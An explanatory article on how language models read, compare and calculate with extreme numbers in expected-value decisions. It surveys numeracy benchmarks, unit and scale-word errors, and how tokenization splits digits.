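# How language models handle extreme numbers in expected-value decisions

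## Why can one misread power of ten reverse a decision?

Expected value is the standard measure for comparing options with uncertain outcomes. It is the sum of each outcome's amount multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning $300 has an expected value of $3, so a buyer who goes by expected value would pay $2 for the ticket but not $4. Insurers and safety engineers make the same calculation with more extreme figures, such as losses in the billions and probabilities of one in a million.

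Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly take part in decisions of this kind. Some advise a person who then decides. Others work as agents, using other software to edit code, send messages or buy things on someone's behalf. In either role, a model may have to handle numbers that people find hard to picture, and mistakes with such numbers are rarely small. Dropping three zeros or confusing "million" with "billion" changes an amount a thousandfold.

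People also get powers of ten wrong. In 2025 the American broadcaster PBS reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had listed an $8 million contract as $8 billion. The listed figure was three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, too high. PBS did not link the error to AI.

### A $500 check against a $2 billion loss

Suppose an agent is about to change a company's software, and the change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $2 billion loss. For $500, the agent can first run a check that is sure to catch the fault. The probability is invented, but the size of the loss is realistic. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that one faulty update by a security company cost the health care sector alone roughly $1.9 billion.

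The expected loss from skipping the check is 1/1,000,000 × $2,000,000,000 = $2,000. The check costs $500, so it is worth running. If the agent misreads "billion" as "million", the expected loss drops to $2 and the agent skips the check. The mistake is hard to spot because every later step is correct, and a reviewer who starts from the same wrong figure will reach the same conclusion.

Expected value counts every dollar alike, and people often have good reason not to. Expected utility is the same sum with each amount replaced by how much it is worth to the chooser:

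EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* repeats an example that Bernoulli gave in 1738. A lottery ticket offers a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. A rich man can reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper cannot, because the ducats he might lose matter far more to him than the extra ones he might win.

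Two further measures describe how far a chooser departs from expected value. The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as a given gamble. If someone would swap a coin flip for $100 or nothing against a sure $40, but not against a sure $39, the CE of that coin flip is $40. The risk premium, as Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, calculate it for rising stakes, is (CE − EV) / EV. In the coin flip that comes to (40 − 50) / 50, or −20%. A negative figure marks a risk-averse chooser and zero a risk-neutral one, who values the flip at exactly $50. (The signs hold for gambles over gains. With losses the expected value is itself negative, and the same formula gives a risk-averse chooser a positive figure.)

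### Six steps from numerals to action

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separate a decision into a belief about what will happen, the utilities of the outcomes, and the action that follows from the two. For extreme numbers it helps to cut more finely. In the example of the $500 check, the agent has to

1. read the numerals, so that "$2 billion" becomes 2,000,000,000;
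2. grasp their size, so that it treats the loss as a thousand times worse than $2 million;
3. estimate whatever the text leaves out, such as the chance of a fault;
4. multiply the probability by the amount;
5. compare the result with the $500;
6. act on the comparison.

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of text handled as single units, which makes reading a number less simple than it looks. An English token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, and long or unusual words are split into several tokens. Anthropic's tutorial *Tokens* shows "tokenizer" split into "token" and "izer". Long numerals are also split into tokens rather than read digit by digit, so a model may receive 2000000000 as 200, 000, 000 and 0.

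A model can also pick the wrong number from a document. In June 2025 ProPublica examined an AI tool that a DOGE engineer had written to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool listed more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were for as little as $35,000, nearly three orders of magnitude less. A companion article on the tool's instructions reported that the model had either taken an irrelevant number from the page or worked from an outdated version of the contract. The tool ran on older models, and the engineer said that staff later corrected the errors. The reasons it gave for flagging contracts also concerned patient care much more than price. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can misread an amount by a factor of about a thousand in real use, but weak evidence that the error determined whether any contract was cancelled.

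An agent can read a numeral correctly and still fail to grasp its size. An umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the right choice depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Rain has a probability of 0.6, and a walker assigns a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, 0 to getting wet and 10 to walking dry and unburdened. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Similarly, an agent that knows a $2 billion loss is worse than a $2 million loss may still choose wrongly if it treats both as simply "very bad".

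Calibration is the match between estimated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on only five, the forecaster has overstated the chance by a factor of four. That error hardly matters for planning a picnic, but an agent that understated the chance of the software fault by slightly more than a factor of four would skip the check.

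Getting the multiplication right depends a lot on whether the model can write out its working. A reasoning mode lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes these steps as extra "reasoning tokens", and developers can set the amount of reasoning from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every level. A model in this mode can write out 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2 × 10³ before it recommends anything, but if the mode is off and the prompt doesn't ask for working, it has to give its recommendation immediately.

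The comparison can also start from the costs. Yamin and colleagues give a threshold for acting,

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN),

where c_FP is the cost of acting when the event is not coming and c_FN is the cost of holding back when it is. In one of their cases, needless support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support pays once the chance of a dropout reaches 100/1,100, or about 9%. In the software example, a needless check costs $500, and skipping a needed one costs $2 billion less the $500 saved. The threshold is therefore 500 / 2,000,000,000, or one in four million. The true chance of a fault, one in a million, is four times as high. If the text never says what a needless check costs, no threshold exists, and the right response is to name the missing figure or to estimate it openly.

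Acting is a separate step because an agent can calculate the expected value correctly and still ignore it. Yamin and colleagues point out that a score based only on final answers doesn't distinguish an agent whose belief is distorted by the stakes from one that has the right belief but doesn't act on it. The first agent might put the chance of a fault at one in a million when asked about the fault alone, then lower it to one in ten million when it hears the stakes, and skip the check. The second might keep its estimate at one in a million, arrive at $2,000, and skip the check anyway.

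### Why errors in powers of ten add up

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For a single outcome with a positive amount,

log₁₀(EV) = log₁₀(probability) + log₁₀(amount).

For the software fault, the right-hand side is −6 + 9.3 = 3.3, and 10 to the power 3.3 is about 2,000. The exponent error of a number is its base-10 logarithm minus that of the true value, so reading $2 billion as $2 million is an exponent error of −3. Because the logarithms add, the exponent error in the expected value is the sum of the exponent errors in the probability and the amount.

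The true expected loss is $2,000 and the check costs $500, so the agent will wrongly skip the check if it underestimates the loss by more than a factor of four, or about 0.6 of a power of ten. Misreading a billion as a million is an error of three powers of ten, about five times that margin.

| What the agent takes the figures to be | Exponent error in the expected loss | Expected loss | Runs the $500 check? |
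|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, one in a million (correct) | 0 | $2,000 | Yes |
| $1 billion, one in a million | −0.3 | $1,000 | Yes |
| $2 billion, one in ten million | −1 | $200 | No |
| $2 million, one in a million | −3 | $2 | No |
| $2 trillion, one in a million | +3 | $2 million | Yes |
| $2 million, one in a thousand | −3 + 3 = 0 | $2,000 | Yes |

The last two rows show why a correct choice is poor evidence of correct numbers. The agent that inflates the loss a thousandfold correctly runs the check, but it would also have paid $1 million for it. The agent that makes two enormous mistakes in opposite directions gets exactly the right expected loss. If the check cost $1, the margin would widen to 3.3 powers of ten, and even the agent that reads "million" for "billion" would correctly run it.

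Two modest errors can also reverse the decision together when neither would alone. Suppose the agent puts the loss at $900 million and the chance at one in 2.2 million. Either mistake by itself leaves an expected loss of about $900, so the check is still worth its cost. Together they reduce the expected loss to about $409, and the agent skips the check. A second source of error also makes a wrong decision more likely when the errors have no consistent direction. Suppose a model's exponent errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of half a power of ten (a figure chosen only for illustration). If only the amount is uncertain, the model wrongly skips the check about 11% of the time. If the probability is equally uncertain and the two errors are independent, that rises to about 20%.

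Most real decisions have more than one possible bad outcome, so the expected loss is a sum of terms, and the logarithms add within each term but not across terms. A model can therefore do much more harm by reading a small term too high than by reading it too low. Say the software change also has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 nuisance, which adds $100 to the expected loss. Reading the $10,000 as $10 removes less than $100 and doesn't change the decision. Reading it as $10 million adds about $100,000, far more than the billion-dollar risk contributes.

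### Three explanations of an odd choice

An agent that skips the $500 check may have made a numerical error at any step before the last. It may also have every figure right but be risk-seeking, and so prefer an almost certain saving of $500 despite the small chance of a large loss. A risk-averse company would buy the check, since it would pay more than $2,000 to remove this risk, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. Or the agent may reject expected value where probabilities are tiny. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* for treating very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) traces back to Nicolaus Bernoulli. If one in a million falls below the agent's cut-off, it would give the risk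 no weight and skip the check.

The explanations are even harder to tell apart when the same figures describe a gain. Suppose an agent can pay $500 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning $2 billion. The expected winnings are $2,000, but many careful people would still refuse. An agent that misread "billion" as "million" would also refuse, because it would calculate expected winnings of only $2, and its refusal would look like prudence too.

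An agent may avoid a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for a larger amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Mikaelson and colleagues make the same distinction for money, and note that their measurements do not separate an agent's distaste for risk from how much use it has for a larger sum.

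Varying the amounts and the probabilities separately can help distinguish the explanations, which matters because each calls for a different remedy. A numerical error is a defect by any standard, and the remedy is better handling of numbers, such as giving the model a calculator or requiring it to write amounts out in full. A calculator won't help if the agent gets the $2,000 right but favors risky bets. In that case, the company has to decide how much risk the agent should take on its behalf and tell it so. If the agent ignores tiny probabilities on principle, the company has to decide whether to accept or overrule that policy, preferably before one of those unlikely events happens.

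Training an agent to be more cautious can make things worse if its actual mistake was misreading a number. Suppose the company sees the skipped check, concludes that its agent is reckless, and trains it to be more careful until it runs the check. The agent still reads $2 million, so it now pays $500 to avoid an apparent expected loss of $2, a ratio of 250 to 1. If it then read the figure correctly and applied the same ratio, it would spend up to $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000.

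## How well do models read, compare and calculate with very large and very small numbers?

*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces research on how language models handle numbers back to about 2018, well before ChatGPT. Some early studies examined whether the internal activity of small models reflected a number's size, and others asked models to add or sort figures from a passage. Later tests mostly used school word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. A model can fail by misunderstanding the story or by getting the arithmetic wrong, and the score doesn't show which. The numbers also tend to be small and convenient, unlike a $2 billion loss or a one-in-a-million chance.

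### Long numbers without working

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that doesn't use word problems. Its 17 tasks include adding two numbers, picking the larger one and returning a particular digit. The numbers are written as integers, decimals, fractions or in scientific notation, which gives 41 workable combinations of task and number format. They have up to 20 digits in the harder tasks and up to 100 in the easier ones. The models had to answer immediately, without a calculator or written working.

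An answer counts as correct only if it matches the true number exactly, but two further measures describe wrong answers. Digit match is the share of digits that agree when the answer is lined up with the true number. Length error, or "dlength", is the number of digits by which the answer is too long or too short before the decimal point, plus the same count after it. Suppose the true value is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321. Eight of 13 digits agree, so the digit match is 0.62. The answer is two digits too short before the decimal point and one digit too long after it, so the length error is 3.

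Both measures differ from the exponent error. In this example, the two missing digits before the point make the answer about 74 times too small, while the extra digit at the end hardly matters, but the length error counts all three digits equally. With scientific notation, both measures can miss a huge mistake. If a model writes 2.5e6 (short for 2.5 × 10⁶) instead of 2.5e9, two of the three digits agree and the length error is zero, but the answer is a thousand times too small.

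GPT-4o became less accurate as numbers got longer. It added integers of up to four digits almost perfectly, and integers of five to eight digits correctly about 80% of the time. Its accuracy dropped to about 40% for nine to 14 digits, the range that includes amounts in the billions, and to about 15% for 15 to 20 digits. It did worse with decimals, where its accuracy fell from 90% in the shortest range to less than 5% in the longest.

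For fractions and scientific notation, the better models' average accuracy was below 20% even in the shortest range. That average covers tasks of very different difficulty. To add 9.92e16 and 9.731e18, a model has to shift one number by two places to line up the digits. Picking the larger of two such numbers takes no calculation, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B did so correctly at least 95% of the time when the numbers had 38 to 40 digits. GPT-4o was correct 36% to 46% of the time on the same task. All the exponents were between 1 and 99, so the results don't cover numbers such as 10⁻⁶.

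The models also had trouble locating and counting digits in long numbers. When Yang and colleagues asked for the digit at a given position in the longest numbers, GPT-4o was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Qwen2's accuracy at counting digits fell from almost 100% in the shortest range to 50% in the next and below 5% beyond that. Models were even more accurate at comparing two integers of equal length with the same leading digits than two that often differed in length. People would find the second task easier, because the longer integer is always larger. A million and a billion differ only in length when written in digits.

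Most of GPT-4o's wrong sums were about the right size. As the integers grew, its digit match fell sharply but its length error stayed low, so it was usually getting digits wrong rather than dropping or adding them. But when models had to pick the larger of two decimals and copy it out, the length error reached 30 to 60 digits for the longest numbers, though the measure doesn't show whether the missing digits came before or after the decimal point.

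### Numbers buried in documents

An agent usually has to find a number before it can calculate with it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, tested how well models do this with NumericBench, a benchmark that includes lists of numbers, stock prices and weather records. One question asks on which date a stock first closed at 61.76 yuan, and another asks for the position of the smallest number in part of a list. Each question has eight possible answers, so random guessing would score about 12.5%.

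GPT-4o found the right item 41.7% of the time in a list of numbers, but only 15.4% of the time in the weather records. On questions that required counting or averaging, it scored between 11.6% and 17.4%. Three undergraduates got all of these right. The stock and weather questions averaged more than 27,000 tokens each, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of searching a long document. Most models did worse when the data included irrelevant columns.

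The arithmetic questions were much shorter. The five models that Li and colleagues tested did about equally well at addition, subtraction and division but extremely badly at multiplication, which expected-value calculations require. The numbers had at most six digits before the decimal point, so none reached a million. In a separate test, models had to count the numbers in a jumble of letters and digits. GPT-4o was right 18.2% of the time for strings of 50 characters and 4.2% for strings of 200.

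### What has changed since GPT-4o

These scores are now out of date. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, ran both benchmarks without tools on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, testing Gemini at both its minimal and its high reasoning setting. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on the Number Cookbook tasks. "Longer" means longer than the numbers Ni treated as familiar to the models.

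| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With high reasoning, Gemini was almost as accurate on longer numbers as on shorter ones. The setting raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points on tasks that required a procedure, such as arithmetic, and by about nine on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting them to another format. But each request used about 21 times as many tokens, and accuracy on the shorter numbers fell by six points. Ni concludes that extra reasoning can introduce errors into sums that a model would otherwise get right.

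The minimal setting probably didn't force Gemini to answer immediately. Its replies at that setting averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting, so it may have written some of its working in the reply. A model limited to giving only the answer might score below 63.4%.

The models ranked differently when the numbers appeared in context. GPT-5.4, the weakest of the three on bare numbers, did best on NumericBench, with 84.2% on arithmetic and 98.3% on questions about lists. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 33.9% on the same list questions. Ni infers that skill with isolated numbers carries over only partly to numbers in text. That is plausible, but some of the scores are odd. On school word problems, Claude did better when the problem had an extra clause (85.5%) than when it didn't (75.7%), and Gemini with minimal reasoning got only 26.4% of the simpler version right. Trouble with the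 required answer format could produce results like these even in a model that can do the sums.

Grading can greatly affect measured accuracy on problems in scientific notation. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave each of five open-weight models 1,000 addition problems with numbers written like 8.23 × 10³ instead of 8,230. The models first scored between 0.5% and 34.7%, but the grading program didn't recognize answers in the form "1.494 x 10^4 liters". Correcting this raised the scores to between 88.6% and 99.6%, and many of the remaining failures were replies that hit the length limit. Only two of the 5,000 answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. Mistral Small 4 scored 99.6% with a median reply of 18 tokens, which leaves little room for writing out intermediate steps.

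Even a model that answers almost immediately no longer fails badly on short numbers in scientific notation. Models are less reliable when comparing numbers written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), GPT-4.1 correctly answered about 94% of questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Models are still weak at arithmetic with long numbers when they have to answer without working through the steps, but reasoning mode fixes much of this.

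Computer code calculates more reliably than language models. *FinVeriQA* (2026) tested models on calculations from company accounts, such as profit margins and changes from one quarter to the next. Mistral-7B, a small model, was right 29% of the time, and the newer Ministral 3 8B was right 72% of the time. A Python program got every answer right and was about 540,000 times faster than Mistral-7B. But code only prevents errors in the calculation. If the model misreads a figure, the program will use the wrong number.

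### Units, scale words and decimal marks

Exact-match scoring counts a wrong last digit and three missing zeros as the same error. Atta-Duncan also checked how many wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. On unit-conversion problems that gave a quantity in a smaller unit, such as centimeters, and asked for it in a larger one, Mistral Small 4 got 301 of 1,000 wrong. Of those wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of ten, 70 by a hundred and 99 by a thousand.

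In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, and the model has to give the total length in meters. Mistral correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimeters, but gave its final answer as 3,630 meters, which is 100 times the correct length of 36.3 meters.

The other four systems got at least 97% of the unit problems right. Nearly all of Mistral's power-of-ten errors came from two of the four types of problem. Its median reply was 11 tokens long, compared with 53 to 205 for the others. Models split text into tokens differently, so these counts aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that Mistral was skipping the conversion because it wrote so little down.

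Models that write out their working can also carry a unit error forward. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted faulty conversions in partly completed solutions and let models continue. In one case, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, used the faulty figure and gave a final answer of 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected by the faulty conversions. Models often went back to check their work after planted arithmetic errors, but frequently continued past unit errors without comment. Many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some apparent mistakes may have been harmless.

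Models seem to compare two quantities more reliably than they convert them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven fairly small models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply as they came close. For pairs within a factor of about 1.6, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in one model's preferences, while two crude cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. These shortcuts cause errors mainly when the quantities are nearly equal, so the models rarely confused lengths several powers of ten apart.

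Models sometimes confuse "thousand", "million" and "billion", but there is little evidence on how often. *FAITH* (2025), a test on financial tables, describes scale error as one of the most significant recurring patterns, and gives the example of "$150" in place of "$150 million". The better models in that test made errors of all kinds 4% to 8% of the time, so their rate of scale errors was at most that high. *Fin-RATE* (2026) has one error category for confusing millions with billions and another that covers confusing percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) reports a "scaling collapse" in small models that had to divide every figure by 10⁴ to state amounts in units of 10,000 yuan.

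Number words are probably not the main obstacle for current models. *LastWords* (2026) tested models on number names in several languages, which have different rules for combining words such as "thousand" with the numbers around them. Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in four of five languages, and its apparent errors in the fifth seemed to come from a bug in the test. Company filings pose a different problem, because the words "in millions" may appear only once, above a table, and the model has to apply them to a figure 30 rows below.

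Some financial tests would miss such an error. The grading program in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) accepts an answer if it is within 2% of the correct one, or would be after multiplying or dividing it by 100 or 1,000. This is reasonable because 12% and 0.12 are the same quantity, and a table may state its amounts in thousands. But the program would also accept 2 million when the correct answer was 2 billion. The researchers separately checked the answers that passed only because of this rule. Most of the cases left after that check were off by a factor of a thousand and depended on the unit in the surrounding text.

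Punctuation can also change a number by a factor of a thousand. In much of Europe, 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but an American would read it as a little over four. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 336 sums in six national formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were generally less accurate with the five less common formats than with the American one. When the models had to answer in the format of the question, they did worst with the European style that puts periods between thousands. We can't tell from the scores how many wrong answers were off by a factor of a thousand. The most extreme cases are also missing, because the researchers dropped 109 of their original 500 sums whose numbers were so large that every model in a trial run failed.

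Percentages deserve more attention than they get in these tests. A probability of 0.01% is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. A model that overlooks the percent sign and reads it as 0.01 makes the event a hundred times too likely, an exponent error of +2. When Atta-Duncan replaced decimals such as 0.25 with percentages such as 25%, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in every system. That is encouraging for ordinary percentages. It is weaker evidence about those below 1%, where dropping the sign still leaves a believable probability. (Reading 25% as 25 doesn't, because no probability exceeds 1.)

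The evidence on miscounted zeros is indirect. Number Cookbook asks models to count digits, but it generates its integers at random, and a random integer almost never contains nine zeros in a row, as 2,000,000,000 does. Neither of the scientific notation tests described above includes negative exponents, which are used to write very small probabilities. A model that scores well on numbers like 8.23 × 10³ may not handle 8.23 × 10⁻⁷ equally well.

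### A few percent or a factor of a million?

Many of the errors that lower a benchmark score would hardly affect a decision. Getting the fourth digit of a ten-digit amount wrong changes the amount by less than 1%. Even the well-known mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 involves numbers that differ by only about 8%. GPT-4o's errors in long addition were mostly of this milder kind, since its answers usually had the right number of digits. A wrong first digit is worse, but if the number of digits is right, the answer is still off by less than a factor of ten.

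The next table applies some of the errors above to the company software example, where the true expected loss is $2,000 and a $500 check would prevent it. The last column shows the expected loss the agent would calculate if it misread one of its figures by the same factor.

| Error | Exponent error | Expected loss the agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| Profit margin of 42.63% becomes 23.93% (*FinVeriQA*) | −0.25 | about $1,120 |
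| Earnings per share of 3.13 become 0.32 (*FinVeriQA*) | −0.99 | about $204 |
| 36.3 meters become 3,630 meters (Atta-Duncan) | +2 | $200,000 |
| "$150 million" becomes "$150" (*FAITH*) | −6 | less than one cent |

The first error would be embarrassing in a financial analysis, but the agent would still run the check. It would also run the check with the third error, which makes the loss look larger, but would skip it with the second or fourth. Errors in units, scale words, decimal marks and percent signs are the most important to look for, because they typically change a number by a factor of 100 or more while leaving its digits intact.

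A model that handles powers of ten well can still make a bad decision if it gets a sign wrong and mistakes a loss for a gain. In *FinVeriQA*, Mistral-7B answered with a rise of 31.48% when the correct answer was a fall of 30.42%. Ministral 3 8B dropped the minus sign in every one of its wrong answers about changes in an amount.

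## How does splitting numbers into tokens cause errors?

A tokenizer is a separate program that cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large sample of text using byte pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words become single tokens, which suits ordinary text, but numbers are split haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024) note in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 doesn't. According to the essay *bpe blues +*, an early tokenizer of this kind kept 2500 as a single token but split 3500 into 35|00, 4500 into 4|500 and 4761 into 4|76|1.

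Newer tokenizers usually cut numbers by a fixed rule. One rule makes every digit a separate token, so 12345678 becomes eight tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models and Meta's early Llama models among those that use it. OpenAI's open-weight models and newer Llama models have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. They cut a number into groups of three from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123|456|78. Cutting from the right would give 12|345|678, the same groups people mark with commas.

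### Why the direction of grouping matters

When 12,345,678 is split into the tokens 123|456|78, the first token stands for 12.3 million. Adding a 9 to the end of the number would make the same token stand for 123 million, and removing the 8 instead would make it stand for 1.23 million. The value of "123" therefore depends on how many digits follow it. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, describes this as non-local information that is much harder to learn.

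Grouping from the right solves only part of this problem. The token 12 still means 12 thousand in 12|345 and 12 million in 12|345|678. But every group is a whole number of ones, thousands or millions, so the model only has to count the groups that follow. With grouping from the left, it also has to check whether the last group has one, two or three digits.

Carrying shows the difference more clearly. Suppose a model adds 12,345,678 and 90,123,572:

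| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | `123` `456` `78` | `12` `345` `678` |
| Second number | `901` `235` `72` | `90` `123` `572` |
| Sum | `102` `469` `250` | `102` `469` `250` |

In the right column, the last groups give 678 + 572 = 1,250, so the last group of the sum is 250 and a 1 carries over. The middle groups then give 345 + 123 + 1 = 469, and the first groups give 12 + 90 = 102. In the left column, the last groups add up to 150, but the sum ends in 250 because the 2 comes from the middle groups. The sum has one more digit than the numbers being added, which shifts every group boundary in the left column. If all three numbers had eight digits, the boundaries would line up in both columns.

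### Experiments on grouping

Singh and Strouse tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, followed by a new problem adding two numbers of seven to nine digits. OpenAI's interface accepts text rather than tokens, so they used commas to force grouping from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Spaces, periods, dollar signs and number signs worked about as well as commas, which suggests that commas didn't help simply because they are common in ordinary text. Accuracy did not recover when Singh and Strouse put separators between the left-hand groups instead, or added spaces around the plus and equals signs, which suggests that the extra tokens didn't help just by giving the model more room to compute.

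Most of the errors occurred when the sum was longer than either number, which moved the token boundaries. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these problems right when the digits were ungrouped. Almost every wrong answer had the right length and the right first three digits but a wrong fourth digit, which is the first digit of the second token. Such an answer is within 1% of the true sum, so it would rarely change a decision.

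GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the examples showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. The effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model.

Researchers with access to the model can regroup the digits without commas. In *Broken Tokens*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct numbers with digits grouped from the right, although it had been trained on digits grouped from the left. Its accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports a smaller gain for the older Llama 3 8B, from 69.9% to 79.1% on addition, and no significant gain on subtraction,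 multiplication or division.

Both experiments used models that had already learned one way of splitting numbers. Hugging Face instead trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch, each with a different scheme, on the same mix of text and code. On problems with three-digit numbers, the single-digit model got 26% right, compared with 11% for grouping from the right, 7% for grouping from the left, and 6% for learned chunks. With five-digit numbers, the scores in the same order were 14%, 5%, 3% and 2%. Tokenization was not quite the only difference, because models with larger vocabularies had fewer layers to keep the total size equal. But Yang and colleagues also found single digits best in models of 0.1 to 3 billion parameters that they trained on one task at a time, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

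In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained tiny models to add three-digit numbers, varying the tokens in the question and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, however the question was split, but models that wrote it as a single token often did not. They explain this as a difference in feedback during training. A one-token answer is a choice among 1,000 possibilities, with no credit for getting two digits right, while a three-digit answer written digit by digit is three choices among ten, with feedback on each.

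The gap was smaller among the best runs. Models that read single digits and wrote a three-digit token averaged 98.9%, while those that read three-digit tokens and wrote single digits averaged 98.6%. Large answer tokens therefore seem to make addition harder to learn, but they don't prevent a model from learning it. Unlike ordinary text, the main experiment also used numbers written backwards, so that carries ran in the same direction as the writing.

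### What newer models use, and where they slip

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers by a few places before adding. In a "close carry" error, it carries when a column adds up to nine, or fails to carry when a column adds up to ten.

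The misalignments match how these models split numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Google's smaller Gemma 3, which split numbers into single digits, usually shifted it by one. But they made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting numbers into single digits doesn't solve the problem.

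A shift of three places could make an answer hundreds of times too large. We can't tell how often that happened, because Bie and colleagues identified misalignments from an answer's first six digits, not its length.

Errors on close carries are harder to explain by tokenization. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes them to the order in which models write digits. Models write from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so a model has to decide the first digit before it has worked out the rest. The models in that study looked only one digit ahead.

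Some developers don't publish their tokenizers, so Bie and colleagues sent numbers to the companies' token-counting services. They found that Gemini 2.5's count rose by one for every digit and Claude Opus 4.1's by one for every three digits or part of three. The counts don't show whether Claude groups digits from the left or the right, since 12345678 makes three tokens either way. Hugging Face mentions a rumor that Claude groups from the right. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, so findings about Opus 4.1 may not apply to later models.

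Differences in how models split numbers make the models harder to compare. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 reported how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models that split them differently without mentioning it. For example, Qwen2's large lead over GPT-4o at comparing numbers in scientific notation may be partly due to their different tokens.

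### One in a million, written four ways

The same probability can reach a model as very different tokens. Applying the splitting rule that Hugging Face prints for Llama 3 gives:

| Written as | Pieces |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | `0` `.` `000` `001` |
| 1e-6 | `1` `e` `-` `6` |
| 0.0001% | `0` `.` `000` `1` `%` |
| one in a million | `one` `in` `a` `million` |

No token appears in all four rows, so the model has to learn from examples that the four forms mean the same thing. Each form also indicates the size of the number differently. In 1e-6, the size depends on the final digit, and changing the 6 to a 9 makes the probability a thousand times smaller. In 0.0001%, it depends partly on the percent sign. In 0.000001, the model has to keep track of the zeros. A single-digit tokenizer would split that decimal into eight tokens, six of them zeros.

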